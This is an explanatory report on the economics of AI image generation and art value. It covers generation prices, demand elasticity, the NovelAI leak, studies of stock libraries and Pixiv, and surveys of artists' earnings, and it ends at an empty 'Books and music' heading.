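# Will image-generating AI make commodity art worthless and leave unreproducible art valuable?

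## What does the argument claim?

Image-generating models are computer programs that turn a written description into a new picture. Writers on technology, philosophy and the art market have put forward several versions of an argument about how the spread of these models will affect the value of art. The argument predicts that pictures people buy only for how they look will lose nearly all their value, because a machine can supply them at almost no cost. It also predicts that works no machine can generate, such as a particular old canvas or a live performance, will keep their value or become more valuable.

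Two purchases illustrate the argument's distinction between commodity art and unreproducible art. A magazine editor needs an illustration for an article on mortgage rates, so she licenses a drawing of a house balanced on a pile of coins from a stock library, a catalogue of ready-made pictures. She will probably never learn who drew it, and she would take a cheaper drawing if it made the point as well. That evening she buys a ticket to a solo dance performance, paying to be in the room while one particular person dances. A film of the show might give her a better view, but it would not put her in the room, and she may have passed over a free one to buy the ticket.

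### What image models do and what they charge

The editor could now skip the stock library. She types a description, gets a picture, and asks for changes in ordinary language, such as a smaller house, a darker sky, or the colours of last month's cover. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion pictures a week with the company's tools, and its fastest model can return one in as little as six seconds at the low quality setting.

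Developers who build an image-generating model into their own software pay for each picture. Blanco (2026), in *Nano Banana 2.1 de Google*, gave the price of Google's October 2026 model as $0.0336 for a picture roughly a thousand pixels wide, down from $0.067 for the previous version, and Loupia (2026), in *Google lance Nano Banana 2.1*, reported the same halving. OpenAI bills by the token, a small unit of model output. Its developers' guide, *Image generation*, lists a rate of $30 per million tokens and gives an example of a picture that uses 823 tokens, or about two and a half cents' worth. Larger and finer pictures use more tokens and cost more. At Google's price, an editor who threw away twenty drafts and kept the next would owe about seventy cents, which is less than her own time would cost.

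The models have limits that matter for some jobs. OpenAI warns that complicated requests can take up to two minutes, and that the models can get lettering wrong, misplace objects in a tightly structured layout, and draw a recurring character differently from one picture to the next. A single drawing for an article is therefore easier for them to produce than a picture book with the same rabbit on thirty pages.

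Printing presses and websites made pictures cheap to copy long ago, but somebody still had to draw the original. Image models now cut the cost of making the original, known as the first-copy cost, to a few cents.

### Commodity art and unreproducible work

Commodity art means pictures that people buy for what they show and how they look, regardless of who made them, such as stock images, routine illustrations and decoration. An unreproducible work is one whose value depends on something a generated picture lacks, such as the history of a particular object, a live event, or an act by a particular author. Much conceptual art is unreproducible in this sense, because its value depends on a particular artist having decided to do a particular thing, and the resulting object may be plain.

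"Commodity" and "unreproducible" describe what a buyer wants from a work, not how good it is. The same picture can be both. A framed photograph of a lighthouse is commodity art to a hotel that needs forty pictures for its corridors, but unreproducible to the woman whose father took it.

The philosopher Michael LaBossiere makes a similar distinction between "named art", whose value comes mostly from its maker's name and fame, and "content art", whose value comes mostly from what the work is. His typical buyers of content art are a restaurant owner with bare walls, a podcaster who needs cheap music in a certain style, and a game designer who wants pictures that fit the adventure but can't afford a famous illustrator. He illustrates named art with two pencil sketches at a university art sale, alike in size, style and skill. One cost $1,500 and the other $250, and the only difference he could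 point to was that one artist was better known.

For pictures, content art and commodity art are nearly the same thing, but named art is narrower than unreproducible art. People buy tickets to hear a local amateur choir, a live event with no famous name attached. A medieval carving by an unknown artist can be precious for its age and for where it has been. Some people also want a hand-painted picture and don't mind who painted it, which LaBossiere treats as separate from wanting work by a particular artist.

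Named art is also too broad a category. A buyer may like a popular illustrator's style without caring whether she drew the picture, and may be content with a generated imitation. Geddes, in *The New Art Forgers*, argues that such imitations make it harder for artists to control their personal brands and for consumers to find authentic work. A famous name protects an artist's sales only among buyers who insist on work she made herself and can verify that she made it.

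### The five steps

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. An image model makes a new picture to order for almost nothing.
2. Where buyers want only the picture, its price falls towards that cost.
3. There are works that no image model can generate.
4. Buyers will go on paying for whatever it is that puts those works out of a model's reach.
5. The abundance of pictures raises demand for those works.

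The prices above make step 1 hard to dispute, at least for single pictures. Step 2 requires low costs, competing sellers, and buyers who do not care who made the picture. A lone seller could keep the price high even if pictures cost little to make. Bertram (2026), in *A note on the threat to art from AI*, points to furniture shoppers as an example of buyers who do not care about the maker. People who go to IKEA for a lamp or a rug mostly just want something that works, looks good and is affordable. A few will pay extra for a rug designed by the textile artist Anni Albers, but he expects most to settle for a machine-made imitation at a fraction of the price.

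Step 3 does not depend on the limits of a model's skill. A model might produce an image that nobody could tell from a photograph of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, but no improvement in image quality would let it produce the canvas he painted, because which canvas he painted is a fact about the past. However, something that is impossible to duplicate may still have no market. Every child's drawing is unique, and almost none of them sells. So step 4 has to add the claim that people care enough about an object's history, being present, or who did the work to pay for it.

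LaBossiere defends something close to steps 3 and 4 by comparing machine-made pictures with the millions of drawings and paintings human artists have already made. Those have not lowered the price of a Monet, and he sees no reason why another hundred thousand pictures from a machine should. The comparison is good for a Monet but weaker for a living painter of modest reputation, whose buyers may be choosing between her canvas and an attractive print.

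Steps 1 to 4 support the weak conclusion that commodity art loses its price and unreproducible works keep theirs. Only the strong conclusion, that unreproducible works rise in price, needs step 5. Suppose a painting sells for $5,000 and a stock illustration for $50, and image models then push the price of the illustration down to five cents. If demand for the painting stays the same, it still sells for $5,000. It used to cost as much as a hundred illustrations and now costs as much as a hundred thousand, so it is a thousand times more expensive relative to illustrations, but the painter earns no more than before. Some of the appeal of the strong conclusion may come from mistaking this change in ratio for a rise in the painting's price.

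For the painting to reach $6,000, more people must want it, or the same people must want it more. Cheap pictures might draw attention to art they cannot replace, as a free recording can send listeners to a concert. People who like to own what others lack might also turn away from pictures that everyone can have. Separately, the economist Alex Imas forecasts that a richer society will spend more on what people make, so rising incomes could also increase demand. But a generated print can fill the wall space where an original would have hung, and when a substitute gets cheaper, people usually buy less of the thing it replaces. Steps 1 to 4 do not establish which of these effects is larger.

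### Four senses of value

"Worthless" and "valuable" are also ambiguous. They can refer to the price of a single work, buyers' total spending, artists' earnings, or what a work means to its viewers, and any of these can change without the others changing.

The price of art can move differently from total spending and from artists' incomes. In a hypothetical market, buyers license 1,000 illustrations a year at $100 each, spending $100,000 in total. The price then drops to $1. If buyers now license 20,000 pictures, total spending falls to $20,000, but if they find uses for 300,000, it rises to $300,000. Illustrators could lose all their income in either case, because the money might go to the companies that run the models. At the expensive end of the market, when a painting by a long-dead artist sets an auction record, living painters may receive none of the money.

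Meaning is even less closely tied to price. A family can treasure a picture that nobody would buy, and an investor can keep an expensive one in a warehouse where nobody sees it. Someone who predicts that commodity art will become worthless may mean that it will sell for a few cents, that the profession will be ruined, or that the public will lose interest in looking at pictures, and evidence for one of these predictions is not evidence for the others.

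### Who has made the argument, and who objects

Kelly, who helped launch the magazine *Wired*, made an early version of the argument in *Better Than Free* (2008), more than a decade before image models came into wide use. He called the internet a copy machine and argued that when copies are super abundant "they become worthless", while things that can't be copied become "scarce and valuable". To make a living when copies are free, creators should therefore sell what can't be copied. He listed eight such things, which he called "generatives" because they have to be produced afresh each time: immediacy, personalization, interpretation, authenticity, accessibility, embodiment, patronage and findability. His example of authenticity was an artist's signature, which raises the price of a lithograph. Embodiment includes concerts, where the music is free but the bodily performance is expensive. Patronage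 is fans' wish to reward a maker, as when the band Radiohead let people name their own price for an album and received, by his figure, about $5 per download.

Kelly's formula already includes the strong conclusion, but he supports it with examples and says little about why it would be true. Free recordings don't reduce the number of concerts, so concerts become scarcer only relative to recordings. He comes closest to explaining the conclusion when he says that money follows attention, but he concedes that much of this money goes to the large companies that help audiences find things.

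Kelly was also writing about copies. His musicians still had to make the song, and he assumed nobody else could make it for them. A reader of his condensed and updated *Better Than Free* objected that machines now reproduce the act of making as well as the finished work, and can supply immediacy, personalization and interpretation on demand. For pictures, this seems right about personalization at least, since image models can make pictures to fit the customer. Authenticity, embodiment and patronage look safer, because they tie the buyer to a particular object, event or person. Kelly maintains that his central theme still stands, and describes the eight qualities as human skills at which AIs are not very good "yet".

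Later writers disagree about how strong a conclusion to draw. The Stanford Review's *The Value of Art in the Age of Digital Creation* draws only the weak one. It argues that most corporate advertisements and personal commissions may go to cheaper models, while famous works keep their value because it rests on the judgement of the art world and the crowds who follow it. On this view, a museum would rather buy one Leonardo than thousands of competent paintings by lesser artists. However, this reasoning depends on fame, so it would apply equally to a famous generated picture. Anny Shaw, who writes on the art market, comes closer to the strong conclusion in a July 2026 essay for Art Basel, the art fair company. She expects scarcity, authorship and reputation to become more prized as "slop" (low-grade generated material) floods the internet.

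One objection to step 2 is that buyers may care more about who made a work than the argument implies, even when they buy decoration. In the 1930s, Walter Benjamin argued that mechanical copying withers the "aura" of the original, which would undermine step 4 if true. The Stanford Review adds that viewers who cannot tell generated pictures from human ones may stop trusting any picture to reward close attention, which would harm human work too. In her Art Basel essay, Shaw worries that the gains may go to a few technology companies and a handful of globally recognised artists.

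Bertram objects that the two kinds of art depend on each other. He starts from Marx's contrast between Milton, who produced *Paradise Lost* as a silkworm produces silk, and the "literary proletarian" of Leipzig, who wrote compendia to order. He no longer takes comfort in the thought that machines threaten only the hack, because artists come out of a milieu of teachers, critics, dealers, suppliers and people who didn't quite succeed as artists, many of whom live by routine work. Art schools cannot survive without these people. Without that milieu, he thinks, some artists like Milton would still appear, but as isolated oddities like Sabato Rodia, who built the Watts Towers.

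## Does cheap generation lower prices and total spending on pictures?

Step 2 of the argument is that the price of commodity art will fall towards the cost of generating it. Anyone who believes this has to explain why free copying did not already have the same effect. People have been able to save stock illustrations from websites for free since the 1990s, yet stock libraries still sell licences.

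### Why free copying did not make pictures free

Copyright is part of the explanation, because it lets the owner of a picture charge for copies that cost nothing to make, and charge different amounts for different uses. *Standard Usage Licenses*, a help page from the commissioned-art marketplace VGen, describes three ready-made licences, for personal use, monetized content and commercial merchandising. An artist can therefore charge someone a little to use a drawing as a profile picture and charge a company more to print the same drawing on mugs.

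Copyright covers only the particular picture. The magazine editor's library can stop her from using its drawing of a house on a pile of coins without paying, but it can't stop another illustrator from drawing a different house on a different pile of coins. Until recently the obstacle was the first-copy cost, because the other illustrator would need most of a day and would want to be paid for it. If a picture costs F dollars to make and c dollars to copy, a seller with n buyers must charge an average of at least F/n + c to break even. With F at $200 and c at zero, a single client has to pay $200, while a hundred clients need pay only $2 each. Stock libraries could therefore undercut commissions by selling the same picture to many buyers, long before machines could draw.

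Image models reduce F itself. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) estimates that a human designer in India charges 150 to 3,000 rupees for a design, while a generated image costs 0.40 to 8 rupees. The estimates are rough because Adobe and Midjourney sell subscriptions and publish no simple price per image. Still, the cheapest human design costs about nineteen times as much as the most expensive generated image.

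Once F is a few cents, the editor has a new alternative to the library, and she won't pay more for a licence than an equally suitable picture would cost her elsewhere. The library's copyright in its drawing is as strong as ever, but it doesn't protect against substitutes that copy nothing from the drawing.

### How far competition pushes the price down

Suppose two companies can each generate a picture for three cents. If one charges a dollar, the other can charge ninety cents and take its customers, and they can keep undercutting each other until the price is close to three cents.

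*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models how cheap generation affects a market that also includes human artists. In the model, a person's costs rise ever more steeply with quality, while a machine's costs stay low up to a quality ceiling it can't pass. Below the ceiling, competition drives the price down to the machine's cost. An artist only slightly better than the machine can charge only slightly more but still has a human's costs, so the middle of the market empties out and artists survive only well above the ceiling.

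The model ranks all work on a single scale of quality, which leaves out much of what clients pay for. An illustrator also works out how to turn a client's vague idea into a definite picture, and a client who uses an image generator has to do that herself. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) includes this effort in a model of a platform that sells human and generated content side by side. In that model, each extra dollar's worth of effort spent on prompts lowers the price of generated content by a dollar, up to a limit. Part of the low price therefore compensates buyers for their own labour, such as the half hour that the editor who pays Google seventy cents for twenty-one drafts may also spend on them.

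*ServImage* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of a designer's paid work image models can do, using 1,070 jobs that clients commissioned on two Chinese crowdsourcing sites between 2018 and 2025, at an average price of $276. Sixteen models worked from the clients' briefs, and trained annotators judged whether a client would accept and pay for the results. The best model, Google's Nano Banana Pro, completed 70.5% of the jobs acceptably and would have earned 82.7% of the total contract value. On portraits, a category that includes ID photos and profile pictures, it would have earned only 25.5% of the value. The annotators were standing in for the clients, and pairs of them agreed on only 68% of a sample of images. Newer models have come out since, so today's scores would probably be higher.

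The best model's earnings in this test came to about $244,000, calculated at the old prices. A client who can get an acceptable web banner for four cents won't pay the $380 that an average job in the digital category used to cost. A high score therefore suggests that spending on such jobs will fall, unless clients order many more of them.

The test allowed no revisions, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge are a normal part of design work. They also note that a client will not consider a picture unless it has the right size and format and is safe from copyright claims. A company about to print a hundred thousand boxes may pay a designer partly to take responsibility for meeting these requirements. Keeping a set of pictures consistent is another problem. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, a study of the art website Pixiv, gives this as the reason an image model's launch affected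 comic artists less than illustrators.

Low costs may not lead to many sales if buyers distrust the product. 404 Media's *AI Generated 3D Models Flood Market* reports that one in six new uploads to CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D digital models, is AI-generated, but that these models earn only one of every ninety dollars in revenue. Low prices could explain some of that gap, but buyers told CGTrader that they cared more about quality than price, and only 4% of those who wanted models for 3D printing said AI works well. Pictures are probably more exposed to cheap competition than 3D models, because a small flaw in an illustration for a mortgage article does little harm, while a bad model can break or fail to print.

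Some buyers want to deal with a person. Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026), in *But Can You Draw It Live?*, interviewed 17 members of a Chinese community that trades commissions of anime characters. Buyers there know about image models and still hire artists, because they value the effort and conversation that go into a design. The interviewees had all taken part in disputes over suspected AI use, so they may care more about human involvement than most people who buy pictures.

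### When a price cut raises spending

Where prices do fall, the effect on total spending depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity people buy for a one per cent change in price. The simplest demand curve has the same elasticity at every price:

Q = kP^(−e)

Here Q is the number of pictures people buy, P is the price of each, e is the size of the elasticity, and k is a constant that depends on the size of the market. Total spending is price times quantity:

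PQ = kP^(1−e)

When the price falls, spending rises if the elasticity e is above 1, because the exponent is then negative, and falls if e is below 1. If the price halves, spending drops by 29% when e is 0.5, stays the same when e is 1, and doubles when e is 2.

In the earlier example, where the price of an illustration drops from $100 to $1, the elasticity is about 0.65 if annual purchases rise from 1,000 pictures to 20,000, and about 1.24 if they rise to 300,000. The elasticity depends on how many uses for pictures people have been giving up because of the price. A magazine with one article on mortgage rates needs one illustration, however cheap illustrations are. Someone who runs a fantasy game for her friends might buy a single portrait at $100, but order pictures of every character and village at $1.

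Spending is a poor guide to how useful the pictures are. Suppose the editor would have paid up to $80 for her illustration and the library charged her $50. Economists call the $30 difference her consumer surplus. If she instead generates a picture that does the same job for 70 cents, her spending falls by almost 99%, but her surplus rises to $79.30. A parish newsletter that would have paid at most $5 for a picture, and used to go without, also gains.

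Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, describes a study of a stock-image platform which found that buyers benefited while generated images crowded out human creators. In Zhang and Zhang's model, however, a large volume of generated work makes everything harder to find, and if buyers mind this enough, they lose more from it than they gain from lower prices.

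### The NovelAI leak

A theft in October 2022 created an unusual chance to see how buyers respond to cheap image generation. NovelAI had just launched an anime image model for subscribers who paid $10 to $25 a month. Within days, hackers stole the model and put it online, where anyone could download it and run it for free.

Zhang, Kwon and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, treated the leak as a natural experiment, an unplanned event that affects one market but not another. They report that image models had barely reached China before then, and that the stolen model spread quickly through Chinese social media. They collected about 197,000 orders from January 2022 to February 2023 on a large Chinese platform where buyers post a description and a budget range, artists offer their services, and buyers choose one.

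The study compares orders for *tachie*, full-length standing drawings of anime characters, with orders for wallpaper. The leaked model was good at *tachie*, but the researchers thought it was unlikely to do wallpaper well. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in wallpaper orders from the change in *tachie* orders over the same period. Anything that affected both equally, such as a national holiday, then cancels out.

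The paper reports that the average price fell by 64%, the number of orders rose by 121%, and total revenue rose by 56%. These figures can't all be percentage changes, because a 64% fall in price and a 121% rise in orders would reduce revenue by about 20% (0.36 × 2.21 ≈ 0.80).

The regression results show that the error came from reading coefficients as percentages. The researchers used the natural logarithms of price, orders and revenue, so that reading is nearly right for small changes but badly off for large ones. A coefficient b corresponds to a proportional change of exp(b) − 1. The coefficients for price and orders do add up to the one for revenue, as they should with logarithms.

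| Outcome | Log coefficient | Change as the paper reports it | Change after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | −0.643 | −64% | −47% |
| Number of orders | +1.21 | +121% | +235% |
| Total revenue | +0.568 | +56% | +76% |

The average price roughly halved, orders more than tripled, and revenue rose by about three quarters. The paper's own figures understate the growth. Dividing 1.21 by 0.643 gives an apparent elasticity of 1.88, well above 1, the threshold beyond which a price cut raises spending.

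The main reason to doubt that elasticity comes from a later version of the paper, in which Zhang and colleagues separate personal from commercial orders. The growth came from cheap personal orders, while commercial prices held steady. An average price can fall a long way when the mix of orders changes, even if nobody pays less for anything. For example, 50 commercial orders at 1,000 yuan and 50 personal orders at 200 yuan have an average price of 600 yuan and a total of 60,000 yuan. If personal orders grow to 285 and both prices stay fixed, the average price falls by 47%, total orders rise by 235%, and spending rises by 78%, almost exactly what the study found. Personal prices may have fallen as well, but we can't tell by how much from the average. The steady commercial prices also cast some doubt on step 2, since commercial clients should care least about who made a picture.

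An elasticity describes how buyers respond to price when nothing else changes their demand. Zhang and colleagues think that demand for artists' work shrank because buyers could generate pictures at home, and that supply grew because artists could start from a generated draft. If demand did shrink, buyers must have been more sensitive to price than 1.88 implies. If excitement about the new tool instead brought in people who had never thought of commissioning a character, buyers were less sensitive than that.

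The study uses the lower end of the budget range in the buyer's post as the price, so an order at 50 to 200 yuan counts as 50. Anything else that raised demand for anime characters but not for wallpaper that winter would look like an effect of the leak. The paper marks its results as highly significant and gives the price estimate a margin of error of a few trillionths of a yuan, but its statistical method can't measure uncertainty with only two categories to compare.

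Artists who were already established on the platform won 97% of the orders, so the extra work did not go to newcomers using the leaked model to undersell them. But the platform's records would not show clients who stopped ordering from artists elsewhere. Cheung's *Is the panic over AI art overblown?* describes Zhang Wei, a Chinese illustrator whom a company hired to draw 65 sketches for novels at 120 yuan each. The client liked his first draft and paid for it, but replaced him with an AI tool a few days later, so he lost most of a 7,800-yuan job.

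Even if the elasticity was 1.88 that winter, it can't stay that high as the price falls to the cost of generation. In the market of 1,000 illustrations at $100 each, an elasticity of 1.88 would mean that buyers take 2.4 billion pictures at four cents each and spend $98 million. Somebody has to find a use for each picture, so the elasticity must eventually drop below 1, after which further price cuts reduce spending.

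### Prices since 2023

The leak study's data end less than five months after the leak, when image models were far weaker than they are now. More recent figures from South Korea suggest that personal commissions have kept growing. Asia Business Daily's *Cookie Place Reaches 43.6 Billion Won in Annual Transactions* reports on CREPE, a commission platform whose users are mostly women in their teens and twenties. Its sales rose from 5.9 billion won in 2022, its first year, to 43.6 billion in 2025. In 2025 the number of commissions grew by 92% to about 1.74 million and their total value by about 70%, so the average price of a commission fell roughly 12% to around 25,000 won.

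This resembles the pattern after the leak, with lower average prices, more orders and higher spending. But if the lower price had caused all the growth in orders, the elasticity would be above 5, which is hard to believe. More likely, the young platform was attracting new users, some of whom placed small orders. The figures come from the company, and we can't tell from them what its users would have spent without image models. The art site DeviantArt similarly claimed in a sponsored article that its creators sold $23 million worth of work in 2025, twelve times as much as in 2022 (Tubefilter, 2026), though some of this was subscriptions to extras such as live drawing sessions.

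In routine commercial work, by contrast, some freelancers report falling prices. Hasan (2026), in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025. One, a former graphic designer, said his fellow freelancers used to have an unwritten rule that nobody would design a logo for less than five dollars, but people were now charging one, two or three. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, and then both template websites and AI. Another said that clients who offered her less would explain, "I can do this with AI, too." That claim can lower the price even if the client is wrong or has never tried. Only three of the 30 described pressure on prices directly, so the interviews show how AI can lower a price but not how often it does.

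The number of freelance image jobs doesn't seem to have grown enough to make up for lower prices. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found that the first public image model had almost no effect on the number of these jobs. But a later study by Demirci and colleagues, which Hasan cites, found that posts for image creation on a leading freelance platform fell by 17% after image generators arrived. If pay per job fell or stayed the same, clients spent less on those jobs in total.

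Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, found that art and illustration made up 1.10% of job posts on the freelance platform Upwork in the first half of 2026, down from 1.24% a year earlier. Graphic, editorial and presentation design also lost 0.14 percentage points but still made up more than a tenth of all posts. Because these figures are shares, the number of art and illustration posts would not have fallen if Upwork's total posts had grown by 13% over the year.

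## What has happened to people who sell pictures?

Counts of job posts measure how much work clients advertise, but not who stops getting work or how much those who keep working earn. Most studies that follow the sellers use difference-in-differences, as the NovelAI leak study did. This method gives the right answer only if the two groups it compares would have changed in the same way without the models.

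### A stock library opens to AI images

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied one of the largest stock-image libraries. Its customers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of pictures, and each picture's maker receives 33% of what the customer pays for it. On a $30 plan with ten pictures, the maker earns about a dollar a month for each picture in use.

In December 2022 the library announced that it would accept AI-generated images, and the policy took effect six months later. Sellers must label these images, and the library suspends anyone it catches lying. It still refuses generated pictures that show real brands because of worries about copyright. The researchers could therefore compare search terms such as "tennis ball", where generated pictures began to appear, with terms such as "Starbucks", where they could not. They collected about 3.3 million images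 by 62,000 sellers under 1,841 search terms.

Relative to the branded terms, the number of active sellers rose by 88%, while the number not using AI fell by about 22%. The paper's introduction also gives increases of 78% in new images and 39% in total sales, but the researchers misread log coefficients as percentages, a mistake also made in the NovelAI leak study. The converted increases are 119% and 48%. *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gives revised estimates from a later version of the study.

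| Change relative to branded search terms | 2025 version, converted | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images, all | +119% | +136% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Active sellers, all | +89% | +47% |
| Active sellers not using AI | −22% | −29% |
| Sales, all | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

In both versions, sellers who don't use AI lost more than a quarter of their sales. The estimates of how much the whole market grew differ much more, and there is reason to trust them less. The library doesn't publish sales figures, so Goldberg and Lam could see only whether anyone had ever bought a picture. They assumed that the purchase came in the month the picture went online. When they spread purchases over later months, following a pattern seen in part of the data, the estimated growth in total sales shrank to about 13%, but sales of pictures made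 without AI still fell by about 34%.

The library charges the same price for every picture and kept doing so when AI images arrived, so the study can't show whether competition from AI lowers prices. It does show that pictures became less likely to sell. Before AI images arrived, about 24% of new pictures under unbranded terms found a buyer. The 2025 version estimates that the rate for pictures made without AI then dropped by 5.6 percentage points, to about 18%. At that rate, a seller would earn nearly a quarter less from the same number of uploads.

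Some sellers left for reasons other than lost sales. In the first six months after the announcement, when the library still had hardly any AI images, the number of sellers not using AI fell by about 16%. They may have left in protest or because they expected their sales to collapse. Some sellers may also have switched from pictures of tennis balls to pictures of Starbucks cups, which would exaggerate the gap between the two groups. To guard against this, Goldberg and Lam also chose the comparison group another way, and got similar results.

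They suspect that most of those who left were weaker sellers. To test this, they trained a program on sales from before the policy to predict how likely a picture is to sell. New pictures made without AI scored slightly higher after the policy than before it. But sales of these pictures became concentrated among fewer sellers, so some of those who left had probably been selling a fair amount.

### Pictures of people, and niche subjects

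The library requires a signed release from any person who appears in a picture, which can be a problem when a generated face resembles a real person. Even so, the number of new images rose by about 145% under search terms that mostly return people, against 87% under other terms. Uploads made without AI fell less under the terms for people, by 17% instead of 23%. Goldberg and Lam suggest that a release from a real model helps human sellers stand out. However, these sellers' sales fell by just under a third in both groups, so the releases may have encouraged them to stay without helping them keep buyers.

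The size of the market made more difference. The researchers divided the search terms into smaller and larger markets at the median of 374 pictures. Total sales rose by 63% in the smaller markets and 35% in the larger ones. Sales of pictures made without AI fell by 23% in the smaller markets and 38% in the larger ones.

A likely explanation is that some subjects had few pictures because they were expensive to photograph, not for lack of demand. A customer looking for a beekeeper in a wheelchair might once have found nothing, so a generated one takes few sales from anyone, whereas a generated handshake competes with thousands of existing pictures. The 2025 paper describes niche markets as "particularly at risk" because AI came to dominate production there, but human sellers lost a larger share of their sales in the crowded markets. Goldberg says human sellers have since been moving into niches.

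### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

On Pixiv, the largest site for anime and manga art, people look at most pictures for free. Artists make money there by turning viewers into paying subscribers, drawing pictures on request, or selling printed books. An artist can therefore lose income on Pixiv if fewer people notice her work, even without losing a sale.

In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee compared about 675,000 illustrators with 60,000 comic artists after NovelAI launched its image model in October 2022. All of them had posted before the launch. By November, 22% of new illustrations on the site they studied were AI-generated, but only 4% of new comics were. Newcomers posted most of the generated pictures, since fewer than one in two hundred established artists had switched to AI.

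Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. The drop was 14.3% for commercial illustrators (those who usually linked to a site where they sold something) and 9.4% for the rest. The drop was largest, about 15%, among the 1% who had posted most often. The least active half posted about 7% more than before, possibly because some of them used AI for a first sketch and drew the rest themselves.

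Viewers' attention fell further than uploads. Each illustration received roughly 28% to 32% fewer bookmarks than it would have if illustrations had kept pace with comics. A bookmark saves a picture to the viewer's collection, so it shows more interest than a view does. The loss was greatest for fan art of the games and series that attracted the most generated pictures, which suggests that the generated pictures drew viewers away. The link between generated pictures and artists' uploads was weaker and could be due to chance.

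The illustrators who faced the most AI competition changed what they drew. They used fewer of the descriptive tags common on generated posts and spread their work over more games and series. An illustrator who had drawn only Pokémon might add Naruto, so that a surge of generated Pokémon images would not make all her posts hard to find.

The Pixiv study doesn't measure income, and fewer than 3% of its illustrators counted as commercial. Some illustrators may also have posted less because they were busy with paid work. Orders for anime characters rose on a Chinese commission platform that same winter. The bookmark comparison would overstate what illustrators lost if viewers who were tired of generated illustrations started reading comics instead, because comics would then have gained bookmarks.

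Artists may also withhold their work for reasons other than competition. In November 2022 the art site DeviantArt introduced its own image generator and made its members' pictures available for training AI by default. Lin found in *Hiding From Generative AI* that digital artists who did not use AI then published 21% fewer works, compared with artists who make physical crafts. Some may have been keeping their pictures out of the training data. Kim, Jin and Lee think such estimates are higher than theirs partly because earlier studies followed popular, productive artists. On Pixiv, these kinds of artists also cut back the most.

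### Are comics still protected?

Comics were less exposed than single illustrations in 2022 because their pictures have to match. NovelAI's model could give a character a different jacket in each panel, even when the user typed the same description, which ruins a page of comics.

Newer models have removed some of this protection. A user can now supply a picture of a character and ask for the same character in a new pose, which 2022 models could not do reliably. But OpenAI still warns that its models may draw a recurring character inconsistently, so somebody has to check a long comic and fix the inconsistent panels. Comic artists are probably more exposed than they were, though still less than people who draw single pictures.

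The Pixiv data end in March 2023, and the comparison would be hard to repeat today. If AI now affects comics too, comic artists are no longer a suitable comparison group, because the gap between them and illustrators could shrink even while both were losing work.

### What official statistics show

Makridis (2025), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, studied the earnings and employment of American artists from 2017 to 2024. His two main sources were employers' payroll reports and a Census Bureau household survey that also covers the self-employed. He compared artistic occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with.

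Makridis reports in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* that composers and music directors score about 0.70 out of 1 on this measure of exposure to AI, special effects artists and animators 0.54, and dancers 0.04. If AI were cutting artists' pay, earnings should have fallen in the high-scoring occupations relative to the low-scoring ones after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. He found no such fall. Most of his estimates are close to zero or slightly positive, but the margins of error are large. The effect on employment is less clear, because some of the more exposed occupations grew more slowly in 2023.

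Artists in the more exposed occupations also began working longer hours in 2022 and were still doing so in 2024. Their earnings rose slightly, but part of that gain had faded by 2024, so some of them may have been working more for about the same money. In W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026), Makridis is "cautiously optimistic" but adds that his research covers only the early days of the technology.

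These results apply less directly to illustrators than the word "artists" suggests. The scores measure exposure to language models, while illustrators compete mainly with image models. The artists studied also include musicians, actors and dancers. Because the study compares artists with other artists, it would not detect a fall in pay that affected all of them equally.

By contrast, *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2023) found that freelancers in the most affected occupations on a large online platform got less work and earned less after ChatGPT's release. The release of image models had similar effects. An employer who needs fewer pictures can stop hiring freelancers immediately, but may keep a staff illustrator on the same salary for years.

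### What artists report

*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. The respondents included illustrators, graphic designers and tattoo artists. Three quarters of respondents made their living mainly from art, and most lived in the United States, Canada or Europe.

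Of those who answered, 54% said generative AI had reduced their income, while 43% were neutral. But 90% said it had reduced their opportunities to earn, so many of these artists felt their prospects were worse even though their income had not yet fallen. Most (80%) believed they were competing with AI, 61% reported disruption to their employment or business, and 57% said they had less bargaining power. A third said they had to finish work faster.

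Their written answers suggest that the losses depend on the kind of client. One illustrator said publishers strongly discouraged AI, but advertising clients less so. Another artist had kept only one freelance contract, for work so specialised that the client would struggle to replace it. An illustrator who also makes traditional prints had gained customers, and credited the spread of AI art for showing how much people care about handmade things.

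The sample probably overstates the harm. Most of the artists heard about the survey through social media, starting with the first author's own contacts, and the invitation said it was about AI's effects on the workplace. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have attracted people with strong or negative views. Of those who took part, 99% disliked generative AI and 85% never used it in their work, so the 54% can't be applied to all professional artists. There is also no figure for how much income anyone lost, and an artist who loses a client may not know whether AI was the reason.

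### Why the statistics and the artists disagree

The survey and the labour statistics could both be accurate, because they cover different people at different times. Makridis's data end in 2024, a year before the survey began, and they include many artists who face little competition from image models. Clients may have replaced more illustrators in 2025, when the models were better.

Averages can also hide losses when people leave a profession. In the revised stock-library estimates, sales of pictures made without AI fell by 28%, but the number of people supplying them fell by 29%, so average sales per remaining seller hardly changed. Someone who looked only at that average would conclude that AI had done no harm. Similarly, a low-paid illustrator who takes a warehouse job is no longer counted among illustrators in the household survey.

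The size of this effect among American illustrators is unknown. Measuring it would require following the same people over several years, including those who give up illustrating. The survey is better evidence that some visual artists have been badly hurt than that most have. Given the statistics, a general collapse in artists' pay before 2025 is unlikely.

### Books and music

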